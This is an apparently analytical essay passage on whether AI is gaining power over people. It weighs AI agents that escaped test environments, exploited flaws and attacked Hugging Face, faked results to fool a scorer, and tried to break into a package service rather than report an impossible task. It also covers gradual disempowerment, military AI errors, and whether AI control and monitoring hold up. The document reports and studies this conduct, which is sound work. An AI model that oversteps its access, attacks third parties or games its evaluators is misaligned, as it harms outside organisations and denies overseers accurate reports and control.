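Loss of control, in the full sense, means that operators can't stop or correct a system. OpenAI could still stop or correct its agents, but didn't know that it needed to. For two days, the agents had real power over Hugging Face, which had not consented and could not immediately get rid of them, before it regained control. These incidents show that AI agents can briefly exercise power against people's will, but they include no example of agents keeping that power once people understood what was happening and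 responded.

### Three readings of the same events

Yoshua Bengio sees the incidents as a preview of a loss of control. The Straits Times reports that he told AFP autonomous action is the central threat, and warned of agents that can "get through cybersecurity barriers and enter any company". OpenAI also calls the attack a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote in a personal post for Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last warning shot.

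On this reading, the limits of the July attack are not very reassuring. The agents misunderstood how OpenAI would score them, got in each other's way and never secured computers of their own, and a more capable group might avoid all three mistakes. That is plausible, but it is a forecast. The agents also entered only a handful of organizations, several of them through test environments that someone had accidentally left online, which is a long way from being able to enter any company they chose.

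Many security practitioners blame the companies instead. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, an alert led staff to a hacking test whose agents were probing the research network, but the people on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI also ran the July tests without the systems it uses elsewhere to monitor agents' reasoning. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It made that estimate in hindsight, but the estimate supports the charge that the company neglected a precaution it already had.

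The cases at Anthropic and Meta fit this reading even better, since both companies blamed faulty test setups and both cases involved Irregular. Paul Cragg, chief technology officer of the security firm NormCyber, told ITPro that agents aim to complete a task and don't reliably understand limits that a human employee would take for granted. If this behavior is predictable, companies should have prepared for it.

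Negligence only partly explains how the agents got out, since they also exploited previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's systems. It doesn't explain why 700 of them then attacked another company. Bengio and the practitioners could therefore both be right. The main question between them is whether agents will keep breaking out after companies take ordinary precautions. In September OpenAI held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly over unauthorized behavior, which is some evidence that the behavior is hard to remove.

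In a September essay for AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agree with the practitioners that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but they don't think those methods will be enough for more capable agents. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and to invest more in control, meaning safeguards outside the model that limit what it can do even if it misbehaves. They also admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

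Their most important claim is that the agents' behavior became widely known while the agents were "still far from causing serious harm" and were bad at hiding their tracks. If dangerous behavior usually appears first in a mild and visible form, people have time to respond before it becomes catastrophic.

They are right that the known harm was small. The claim about hiding is weaker, because the agents were mostly not trying to hide from people. At least 96 of the agents' records contained faked results, apparently from small trials of a method for deceiving the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found many attempts to get around automatic security checks, but only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to deceive humans. We can learn little from these agents about how easily people would catch agents that did want to deceive them.

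### Incidents that nobody has found

Only detected incidents can be counted. The security company Manifold has listed 59 publicly reported cases, up to September 2026, in which agents took harmful actions that their operators didn't intend. The median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* ITPro reports that OpenAI and Anthropic could be investigating tens of thousands of security breaches by their agents, but it doesn't explain what counts as a breach, so that number is hard to interpret.

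Counting only known cases also makes agents look more careless than they are. Suppose careless agents caused 80 incidents and careful agents caused 20, and people detected 90% of the careless cases but only 10% of the careful ones. They would know of 72 careless cases and two careful ones, so careful agents would account for less than 3% of known incidents but 20% of all incidents. These figures are invented, but the bias exists whenever careful agents are harder to catch, and it weakens the argument that people will notice dangerous behavior early.

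Undetected cases are a good reason to think that small intrusions are more common than the public list suggests, but only a weak reason to think that AI agents have already secretly made large, lasting gains in power. An agent can copy a file without anybody noticing, and two of the three organizations in Anthropic's review had noticed nothing. Holding large amounts of computing power or money for months would be much harder to hide, because somebody pays for the computing power and somebody is missing the money.

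Another objection is that failures in tests do not necessarily predict failures in ordinary use. OpenAI had turned off safeguards to see what its models could do, given them hacking tasks that were often impossible, and let some of them run for days. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack the surrounding computer systems fell by a factor of more than 100.

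That is a large improvement, but many more agents work for customers than take part in tests. If one test run in 100 went wrong, a hundredfold reduction would leave one in 10,000. If customers gave agents a million long tasks a day, 100 would still go wrong. Most of these failures would probably be minor, and other safeguards might stop some of them.

The behavior also occurred outside hacking tests. On May 8, two months before the attack, OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet to complete. The task required Google Drive files that the agent couldn't reach because it had no internet access. The agent tried to break into the software package service to get online instead of reporting that the task was impossible. It failed, but the file it left there was an early step toward the agents' first message board, which other agents began using within a week.

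## The argument from decisions gradually handed to AI

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face took access that nobody had offered them. AI systems could also gain power without taking anything, if people keep giving them work and decisions because it pays to do so. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could leave humanity permanently unable to steer its own economy, culture and governments. No AI system would have to seek power, and each one could be doing exactly what its operator asked. The argument has six steps:

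1. Markets, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they can't function without people's work and cooperation.
3. If AI does the work, institutions need people less, and people lose much of their influence over them.
4. Where institutions already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
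5. The economy, culture and the state influence one another, so a failure in one spreads to the others.
6. If all three drift away from what people want, people end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

### Why institutions need people

People in rich countries can buy a cup of coffee because thousands of strangers grow, ship and brew it for money. They can pay for it mainly because someone pays them for their own work. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumers account for about 70% of US spending, and that workers have received about 60% of US income for over a century. Such an economy serves people's needs because people do most of the buying and much of the producing.

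Governments depend on people too, which is also a premise of the argument about AI-enabled coups. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence made states more responsive to their citizens. States had to build schools to get skilled workers, and they had reason to extend political rights if they wanted a motivated army.

The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas spread from person to person, so an ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them. If AI systems write, recommend and discuss most of what people read, an idea could keep spreading however much it harms the people who believe it. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody and sometimes hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and those texts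 became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behavior in a model from a different company. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

It is hard to test whether institutions treat people well *because* they need them, since every society so far has needed most of its people. The closest comparison is with states that live on oil money, which the intelligence curse also relies on. Many countries pay for the lifelong care of people who will never work, fight or pay taxes, which suggests some goodwill. But those people have relatives who do, so the example doesn't separate goodwill from need. It seems reasonable to conclude that need is one reason among several, and that losing it would be dangerous, though this isn't enough to predict what would happen.

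### From replacing workers to changing the law

People might expect the state to restrain the economy, and public opinion to restrain the state. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies can use money to weaken both. Here is how that might happen among insurers, in an invented example:

1. One insurer replaces most of the staff who assess claims with AI and cuts its prices. Its rivals have to do the same or lose customers.
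2. Money that used to pay wages goes to the insurers' owners and their AI suppliers. The former staff can no longer strike, and their union loses its members' dues.
3. The companies spend some of this money on lobbying and advertising. They ask lawmakers to let AI reject claims without human review, and they tell the public that human review makes insurance expensive.
4. Lawmakers agree, partly because the companies now pay taxes that the staff used to pay. Human reviewers become an avoidable cost, so the insurers replace them as well.
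5. The companies begin the next round richer, facing fewer people who have the money or the expertise to oppose them.

Companies can do much of this without AI. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades shaping policy and public attitudes. AI would add a workforce with no interests of its own to defend in step 2.

Existing rules favor replacing employees with AI. If an employee earns $50,000 and her employer pays another $10,000 in payroll taxes and insurance, an AI system that costs $55,000 is cheaper for the employer, even though it costs more than her salary. Lawmakers could remove this advantage by taxing AI, but the companies in the example would lobby against it.

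For most of this process, power goes to the companies' owners. It reaches AI only if competition forces them to stop checking what their systems do. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to happen, because AI will work too fast and on too large a scale for people to supervise, and a company that insists on supervision will fall behind. This step is less convincing than the rest of the loop. A policyholder whose claim an AI system wrongly rejects can do little about the system, but an owner losing money because of it has both a reason and the authority to replace it.

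A government could try to break the loop by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues answer that this makes people depend on a state that no longer depends on them. They call this shifting the burden, because the plan works only as long as the government wants to help.

### Why rising pay might not be reassuring

Workers' pay could rise even while AI is making them dispensable. Kulveit and colleagues include a chart, based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise as AI spreads and then collapse shortly before AI can do everything.

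A standard formula from economics gives the same pattern. Let *M* be the amount of work that machines do, *L* the amount that people do, and *s* the share of income that goes to workers. Then

output = M^(1 − s) × L^s

and workers together earn *s* times the output. Suppose that machines always do 100 units of work for every unit that people do, but that they become able to do more kinds of task, so that *s* falls from 60%. The table sets output and pay at the start to 100.

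| Workers' share of income | Output | Workers' total pay | Output lost if a tenth of workers strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 100 | 6% |
| 50% | 158 | 132 | 5% |
| 20% | 631 | 210 | 2% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 167 | 1% |
| 5% | 1,259 | 105 | 0.5% |
| 1% | 1,514 | 25 | 0.1% |

When workers' share has fallen to 20%, they earn twice as much as they did at the start, but a strike does only a third as much damage. By the time their pay has fallen back to roughly where it started, a strike does less than a tenth of the original damage, so workers who waited for a pay cut before organizing would have waited too long.

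The figures are invented, and the formula treats all workers alike. A few hundred electricians who keep data centers running might have far more bargaining power than the average suggests. But the example shows why workers' share of income is a better warning sign than their pay. That share stayed near 60% while tractors, assembly lines and computers transformed work. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could be different, because earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the more complex ones. Their data predate the 2026 models, so they can't show whether the share has begun to fall.

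### Whether people would resist

The insurers in the example meet no serious opposition, which Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, considers the main fault of the argument. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he examines Kulveit and colleagues' paper together with a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He objects that every feedback loop in both makes things worse, and that neither includes people who notice what is happening, get angry and change its course.

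He describes several ways that could happen. People act on their beliefs about a technology, right or wrong, just as a rumor that a bank is failing can make it fail. Those beliefs can then turn into organized movements. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, the Writers Guild of America went on strike partly over AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens today are highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize than the textile workers were. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on the technology, and people who have lost their jobs or their independence to it.

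Personal relationships with AI could lead people to defend it or to resist it. Jedlička cites an experiment in which children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. Adults who grow up with such attachments might defend AI. But psychologists have found that people who feel somebody is restricting their freedom often fight to restore it, and an AI caregiver that tells people what to do might provoke that reaction.

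Jedlička also expects the paths of different countries to diverge, because the European Union has strong protections for workers, the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over companies and public debate, and the United States mostly leaves AI companies alone. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, write of a "global and permanent" loss.

Jedlička's own proposal is a "social singularity". In discussions of AI, a singularity usually means a technical breakthrough after which everything changes. A social singularity is a social upheaval set off by people's expectation of that breakthrough, and strong enough to redirect the development of AI. If enough people believed a warning that AI will take over, their reaction could prevent the takeover.

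Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice that they were losing control and coordinate to resist. They answer that the pressure on each institution makes the others harder to defend, and they expect AI to help governments predict and stop unrest. Jedlička rightly finds this too brief. A claim that people will permanently lose control needs a much fuller account of what happens when they fight back.

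But his examples don't show that fighting back would work. The British government used soldiers against the machine-breakers, and the machines stayed. The screenwriters did win a contract that limits how studios may use AI, but they could because the studios needed scripts. Resistance succeeded where employers still needed the people who resisted, as Kulveit and colleagues' argument would predict. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect people to take functions back, and Kulveit and colleagues give a reason they might become less able to, so if both are right, resistance is most likely to work early.

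The disagreement about countries is harder to settle. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a country that limits AI gives up some growth, so the strongest economies might end up in the countries where people have the least influence. That is possible, but a country doesn't have to be the strongest to govern itself. Many small countries do so next to much larger neighbors, though they depend on those neighbors' restraint and on alliances that a very large economic gap might strain.

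Jedlička concedes that today's protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. He also concedes that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted it, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades. He warns against assuming that people will escape this danger just because they escaped earlier ones. His paper gives better grounds for thinking that the future could take different paths than for expecting a good one.

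### Keeping votes and shares without working

People who stopped working could still vote, as pensioners do, and could own companies that AI runs. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to matter less. A politician might ask an AI system which law to pass, how to write it and what the existing law says. Officials would then use AI to apply the law, and a citizen who wanted to challenge the result might need AI to understand it. The people legally in charge would keep their positions but, like Dahl's company president, might only announce decisions made elsewhere.

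This risk is real, but complicated laws alone would not bring it about. Hardly anyone can read a modern tax code, yet voters still remove governments that raise their taxes, because they can see the effect on their own money. Elections become a weaker check on government when voters can't tell which decision harmed them, or when every party relies on the same advice. The first problem is already common, and AI could make both worse.

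Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that owning capital doesn't preserve power during rapid growth. England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution with most of the country's wealth and influence, but lost ground to factory owners who used new technology better. By the same logic, AI-run businesses might outgrow everything that people who own shares hold.

The aristocracy's decline is a less frightening precedent than it sounds, because it took generations, many families stayed rich, and the power went to other people who had to live under the same laws. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but direct less and less of what happens, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't meet their basic needs. The history of the aristocracy supports relative disempowerment. For absolute disempowerment to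 occur, AI-run businesses would have to outbid people for land and energy while governments did nothing, or property rights would have to fail.

Kulveit and colleagues give no probability for any of this, but they quote Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, who sees a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, most likely between 2030 and 2040. His judgment seems far too confident, because so many steps in the argument depend on how people respond.

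### Taking decisions back

If delegation turns out badly, people can in principle end it. An insurer whose AI system rejects valid claims can hire claims staff again.

What Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment could make this difficult. Students stop training for a job once they expect AI to do it, and employers stop teaching it. This can start years before AI is good enough to do the job, because a career can last 40 years and few people want to enter one that may last five. An insurer that changed its mind a decade later would find few experienced people to hire. The shortage would also make AI look more necessary than its quality justified.

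Competition makes it harder for anyone acting alone to take decisions back from AI. If human review adds 5% to an insurer's prices, customers may leave before they find out that its decisions are fairer. A law requiring every insurer to use human review solves this, and governments often impose such requirements, for instance on airlines and banks. Kulveit and colleagues recommend mandatory human oversight of critical decisions but regard it as a stopgap, since companies have more reason to evade a rule the more it costs them. That is true of every safety rule, yet many have lasted because governments paid inspectors to enforce them.

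A single company that delegates too much usually harms only itself and its customers, and it can recover. The danger is that many institutions will delegate the same work at about the same time, and none will keep the skills the others would need to recover.

### Persuasion and understanding

People who could take a decision back from AI might not want to if AI has persuaded them that things are going well. Kulveit and colleagues worry about AI that finds psychological weaknesses faster than advertisers can, and about AI companions that people trust as friends. Jedlička adds that companies design these systems to keep users engaged, which can make a chatbot agree with whatever a user already believes. He notes that heavy use has been associated with delusions in vulnerable people.

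In a contest between people, much of this power would cancel out. If each of two parties uses AI to win over an extra 3% of voters, the election result stays about the same. But the power wouldn't cancel out if all the systems leaned the same way. If the main AI models, whoever runs them, made their users slightly more willing to rely on AI, that would be power in Lukes' third sense. No rival campaign would push in the other direction, and the effect would be too gradual for most people to notice.

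Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, gave a related warning in an editorial in *Science*. According to a summary in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai, they describe three trends that reduce people's understanding of AI. AI increasingly designs and improves other AI, through processes too complex for people to follow. AI systems that work together may develop ways of communicating that drift away from human language. And by analyzing people's behavior online, AI learns to recognize their fears, insecurities and need for approval. Horvitz and West think the greatest danger is this loss of understanding, rather than AI's growing strength.

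People do control many things they don't understand. Doctors used anesthetics safely for over a century without knowing exactly how they work, because they could quickly see whether a patient woke up. Judging by results fails when the results are slow to appear or hard to judge, as with an AI system that advises on criminal sentences or on how to train its own successor. It also fails when people understand AI less and AI gets better at predicting what will satisfy its supervisors, because a system can then satisfy them without doing good work.

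### The Chinese ship

Armies have the strongest reason to delegate quickly, because a slow decision can lose a battle. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Fujimoto and Benz apply Kulveit and colleagues' argument to armies. They argue that once AI is faster and cheaper than human operators, a general who refuses it may look irresponsible, and that as operations speed up, people can no longer check them properly. David Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told the L.A. Times (*Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026) that people already delegate "life-or-death decisions like who to kill in a war".

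In January 2026 Pete Hegseth announced a plan to give AI tools to about three million US military and civilian staff. According to TechRadar's *It almost started a war*, more than 1.3 million of them used the Pentagon's system, GenAI.mil, and wrote tens of millions of prompts within five months. That is an average of roughly 15 to 75 prompts each, so although many people had access, most used it only lightly.

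Even light use of AI can cause serious trouble. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, CNN) describes a document that circulated in the military that spring, during the war with Iran. The document claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program.

Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives CNN's account of the incident. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined that intelligence with public sources and intercepted communications, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which one source told CNN "almost started a war". Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials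 examined the report more closely, discovered that its conclusion had come from a chatbot, and called off the operation.

The story depends on four unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not comment. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying or whether the chatbot was commercial.

People made every decision in this case. The analyst chose to ask the chatbot and to believe it, commanders prepared the boarding, and officials stopped it. The chatbot greatly affected what they did, which counts as power by Dahl's measure. But it wasn't trying to bring about a boarding, and it did nothing to keep the operation from being stopped. People also make such mistakes without AI. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and an inspection found none.

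The analyst used AI to format the report, so it looked like the documents commanders were used to trusting. They trusted those documents because somebody had normally weighed the evidence before writing them. AI now made it possible to produce a document that looked the same when nobody had done so. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune* cites CNN's sources as saying that AI had increased the pressure on analysts to work fast, and that younger analysts were more likely to trust it without enough questioning. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that comparable errors had happened before, and that the armed services have no common guidelines for catching them.

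The officials could reverse course because they still had time, the authority to cancel, and evidence they could check for themselves. Fujimoto and Benz describe a case with much less time. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to judge whether the report was real. He declared a false alarm, and it later turned out that the satellites had detected sunlight on clouds. If the system had launched a counterattack automatically, he would have had no decision to make.

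Even with enough time, a second look might have repeated the mistake if every source on the Chinese ship had passed through the same chatbot. The case is good evidence that people under pressure will act on AI's conclusions without checking them, and that they can still stop when somebody does check. It doesn't show how often nobody checks, because a false report that no one examines doesn't become a news story.

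### Telling useful delegation from lost control

Kulveit and colleagues say that how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence is an open question. The measures they suggest tracking include the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, the amount of money AI spends unsupervised, and the complexity of laws. Fujimoto and Benz warn that in the military, human control could shrink so gradually that no one notices until it is gone.

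The suggested measures would show how much people delegate, but a society could delegate a great deal and still be able to take it all back. A better test is whether people can still tell when AI is wrong. The official who decides on emergency housing loans with an AI adviser could be tested this way if her office planted 20 wrong recommendations among 400 files. If she rejected 17 of them in the first year and accepted everything else, she would agree with the adviser on 96% of files. If she rejected only five three years later, she would agree with it on 99%. Someone who looked only at the rate of agreement might conclude that the adviser had improved, when the official was missing more of the planted errors.

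Catching an AI adviser's errors is of little use if the office can't work without it. The office could test this by switching the adviser off for a week every few months, as airline pilots practice flying by hand. If the backlog clears within days, the office is still delegating. If the backlog grows with each exercise, the office is losing the ability to take the work back, even though the official still has the formal authority to decide.

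The two tests help applicants only if somebody acts on the results. An office that saves money by not checking may accept an official who approves whatever the adviser marks. Applicants need a way to appeal to a person who can read the file without the adviser's help and has the time and authority to overrule the adviser.

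## The argument that AI is spreading like earlier technologies

The best-known argument that no decisive shift has occurred is that putting a new technology to use usually takes decades, and an office can hand decisions to AI only as fast as it puts AI to use. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They also call electricity and the internet "normal", so the word doesn't imply a minor effect. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026), published in their *AI as Normal Technology* newsletter, they write that AI will "only" have as much impact as the industrial revolution. They describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and object to the picture of it as a separate species that decides its own future.

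### From a new method to a new way of working

The argument depends on the stages between a better model and its effects on society. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people learn to use the products, and institutions eventually reorganize around them. Better models speed up the early stages much more than the late ones. The AI examples in this table come from Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, which share the essay's title.

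| Stage | Electricity in factories | AI | What limits the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Generators and motors | Large language models | Research |
| Products | Motors that a factory could buy | A code editor with AI built in | Making the method reliable and useful |
| Early adoption | Owners replace the steam engine with a motor | People make simple apps for themselves | How quickly people learn |
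| Reorganization | New buildings, with a motor on each machine | Highly personalized software | Investment, management, law |

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but electricity did little for factory productivity for nearly 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor take this example from the economic historian Paul David. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts connected the shaft to the machines. The first owners to electrify replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept the shaft and belts, which saved some fuel but little else.

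The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. But this required new buildings, new management methods and differently trained workers, so an owner with a sound old factory had good reason to wait until it wore out.

Radiology is one sign that AI may be spreading as earlier technologies did. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic has since adopted more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton has withdrawn his forecast.

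Testing also causes delays. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss self-driving cars and agents that book travel. Developers can find and fix these products' failures only after they occur in real conditions, and people may not want to use the products while that is happening.

Slow adoption matters to the balance of power because, on this view, AI gains power only where people use it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. They add that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. A model that became ten times better at legal argument still couldn't appear in court until the court allowed it. In their account, people keep control by deciding, in thousands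 of separate places, where to use AI and what to give it access to. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to become a growing part of most people's jobs.

### How far AI has spread

Company surveys are the usual evidence on AI adoption, but they are easy to misread when the questions change. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they use AI. Until late 2025 it asked about using AI to produce goods or services, and about one in ten firms said yes. It then began asking about AI in any business function, and the share rose to roughly 17%. A bakery that used a chatbot to write a job advertisement could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one without changing how it used AI. Only figures from the same version of the question show how fast adoption is growing.

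Using AI also differs from profiting from it. In a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 88% of organizations used AI in at least one part of the business, but only about a third had begun to scale it up, and 39% reported any effect on their profits. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same distinction for individuals. Almost a year after ChatGPT users got access to reasoning models, fewer than 1% chose one on any given day.

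That example also points to a difference from earlier technologies. With GPT-5, OpenAI made ChatGPT select the model automatically, and the use of reasoning models rose sharply, as the guide acknowledges. The change removed the obstacle at once without users learning anything new, whereas nobody could have changed the layout of a thousand factories at once.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence from inside a company. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before somebody merges it. The company paid for AI tools without limits, so He and colleagues regard its results as closer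 to a best case than to an average.

It took ten months to reach the goal. Developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To find out how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it, and used colleagues whose use hadn't changed to allow for company-wide trends. In their basic model, starting to use AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.15, accumulated use multiplied it by another 1.57, and the CTO's announcement by 0.95, so that

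1.15 × 1.57 × 0.95 ≈ 1.72

The announcement alone had no effect, and most of the gain came with months of use. A stricter estimate, which compares developers only within the same month, is 1.46. Both figures are uncertain because productive people may use AI more.

Old code, rather like old factories, gained less from the new technology. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, an increase that is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The newer repositories also use more modern programming tools, so their age may not be the whole reason for the difference.

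These results make some earlier skepticism out of date. In 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers worked 19% slower with AI. The experiment was careful, but it tested the tools of early 2025 and is no longer a good guide to how AI affects programmers' work.

More pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful software, and He and colleagues say they can't measure what the added code accomplishes. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied software releases as well as code, and found that AI led to far more code but few additional releases. Somebody still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade customers to install it. This is what Narayanan and Kapoor's argument predicts.

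### Who checked the code

The same company is a less reassuring example of people keeping control. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%. For every 100 pull requests before, 11 had no human review; afterward there were 310, and about 99 had none. The number of pull requests without human review therefore grew about ninefold, while output per developer doubled.

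Human review also declined. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. The share covered by automated reviewers rose from 19% to 84%.

This doesn't seem to have made the code much worse. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, although that measure would miss security holes and code that nobody will understand in five years. One company doesn't prove a general pattern, but *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research that found that many AI-written pull requests get no review, and that people often supervise the AI agent instead of checking its code independently. Another study it cites found 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code when people did the reviewing. AI-written code evidently takes more work to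 check, and each reviewer now has more of it.

People in the company still decide where to use AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor's argument requires, but they decide much less about what it does there. This remains delegation because managers could order full human review, though output would fall. However, neither a measure of adoption nor the company's own target, which it met, would show that people now decide less.

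### What the authors have revised

In September 2026, after the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in AI as Normal Technology that they had trusted companies too much and paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test models. They said they had also underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, and so underestimated how quickly it could improve in fields such as hacking.

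The most serious omission in their argument is the risk that arises while AI is being developed. If risks arise only when people deploy AI, every hospital, bank and court that considers using it has a chance to prevent harm. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and most of them ran on a research model that no customer had ever used. Hugging Face had made no decision about adopting the model, so it had no chance to prevent the attack that way.

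Hacking is also an awkward case for the theory because an agent can do all of it through a computer, and the victim doesn't have to cooperate, buy anything or reorganize. Narayanan and Kapoor now say that cyberattacks are unusual in ways that let agents carry them out autonomously, and that AI might give attackers an advantage. They also argue that most cybercriminals use simple methods because their main difficulty is turning a break-in into money. That difficulty may limit how much crime increases, but it wouldn't have restrained OpenAI's agents, which were looking for information about a scorer and had no need to sell it.

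They also sound less confident about control. In 2025 they wrote that keeping AI under control without relying on its good intentions "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and required no scientific breakthroughs. In 2026 they call it "not a solved problem" and want investment in new methods. They are still cautiously optimistic, and others share their view of the incidents. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, for example, Thallam (2026) blames faulty test environments. But control that requires research, new tools and reorganized companies must also spread through institutions, which they themselves say is slow.

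They think the early discovery of the agents' behavior supports their prediction that AI's dangers would emerge gradually. They add that the public reacted fiercely to fairly minor harm, but leave open whether this reaction will change what companies do.

Slow spread gives people time to respond to AI but doesn't ensure that they will use it, and Narayanan and Kapoor provide some of the best evidence that they might not. They point out that at least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations on pandemic preparedness since 2009, and that governments never carried out most of the recommendations. A report published before COVID estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1 to $2 per person a year in most countries. If governments wouldn't spend that on a danger they understood, a few decades' notice about AI may not be enough.

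### What could count against the theory

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more skeptical of their theory, which predicts slow effects even if models improve rapidly. Their position is consistent, and neither the Riemann proof nor METR's time horizons refute it, but it also makes the theory hard to test. They describe the theory's core as "almost tautological" and a very weak claim.

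Narayanan and Kapoor make some testable predictions, including that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both skills matter for power, since a system that can't act physically could still achieve its goals by predicting and persuading people who can. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, objected that evolution never selected people for forecasting, so there is no reason to expect them to be near the limit of what is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that the world's unpredictability sets the limit, and that trained people with simple software already get close to it.

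The reply is plausible for elections, where the information available in advance is limited. It is weaker for persuasion, where an AI system can hold a million conversations and learn from every one. If an AI system beat skilled people at debating, or at raising money for charity, the prediction would be much harder to believe, though not strictly refuted, because a donor isn't clearly acting against her own interests.

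In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor thought that AI researchers were "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement. Full self-improvement hasn't arrived, but METR's findings at Anthropic a year later already make that claim look wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider the claim central to their argument, since they expect outside limits to hold anyway, but they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if self-improvement is achieved.

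Another weakness of the comparison with electricity is that AI might do more of the reorganizing itself, which could shorten the stage that held electricity back for decades. Factory owners needed people to design the new buildings and retrain the workers. A participant in the online discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* observes that brain power became more important when machines replaced muscle power, and asks what people will do if machines replace brain power too. Laws, contracts and old habits would still take time to change, and the evidence from He and colleagues' company suggests that for now even a rich and enthusiastic firm needs many months.

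### Skeptics of the technology itself

Other skeptics, whose predictions have held up less well, think that current AI can't become powerful because the technology is a dead end. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves with the table when somebody pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots trained on text were correctly answering what would happen to the object.

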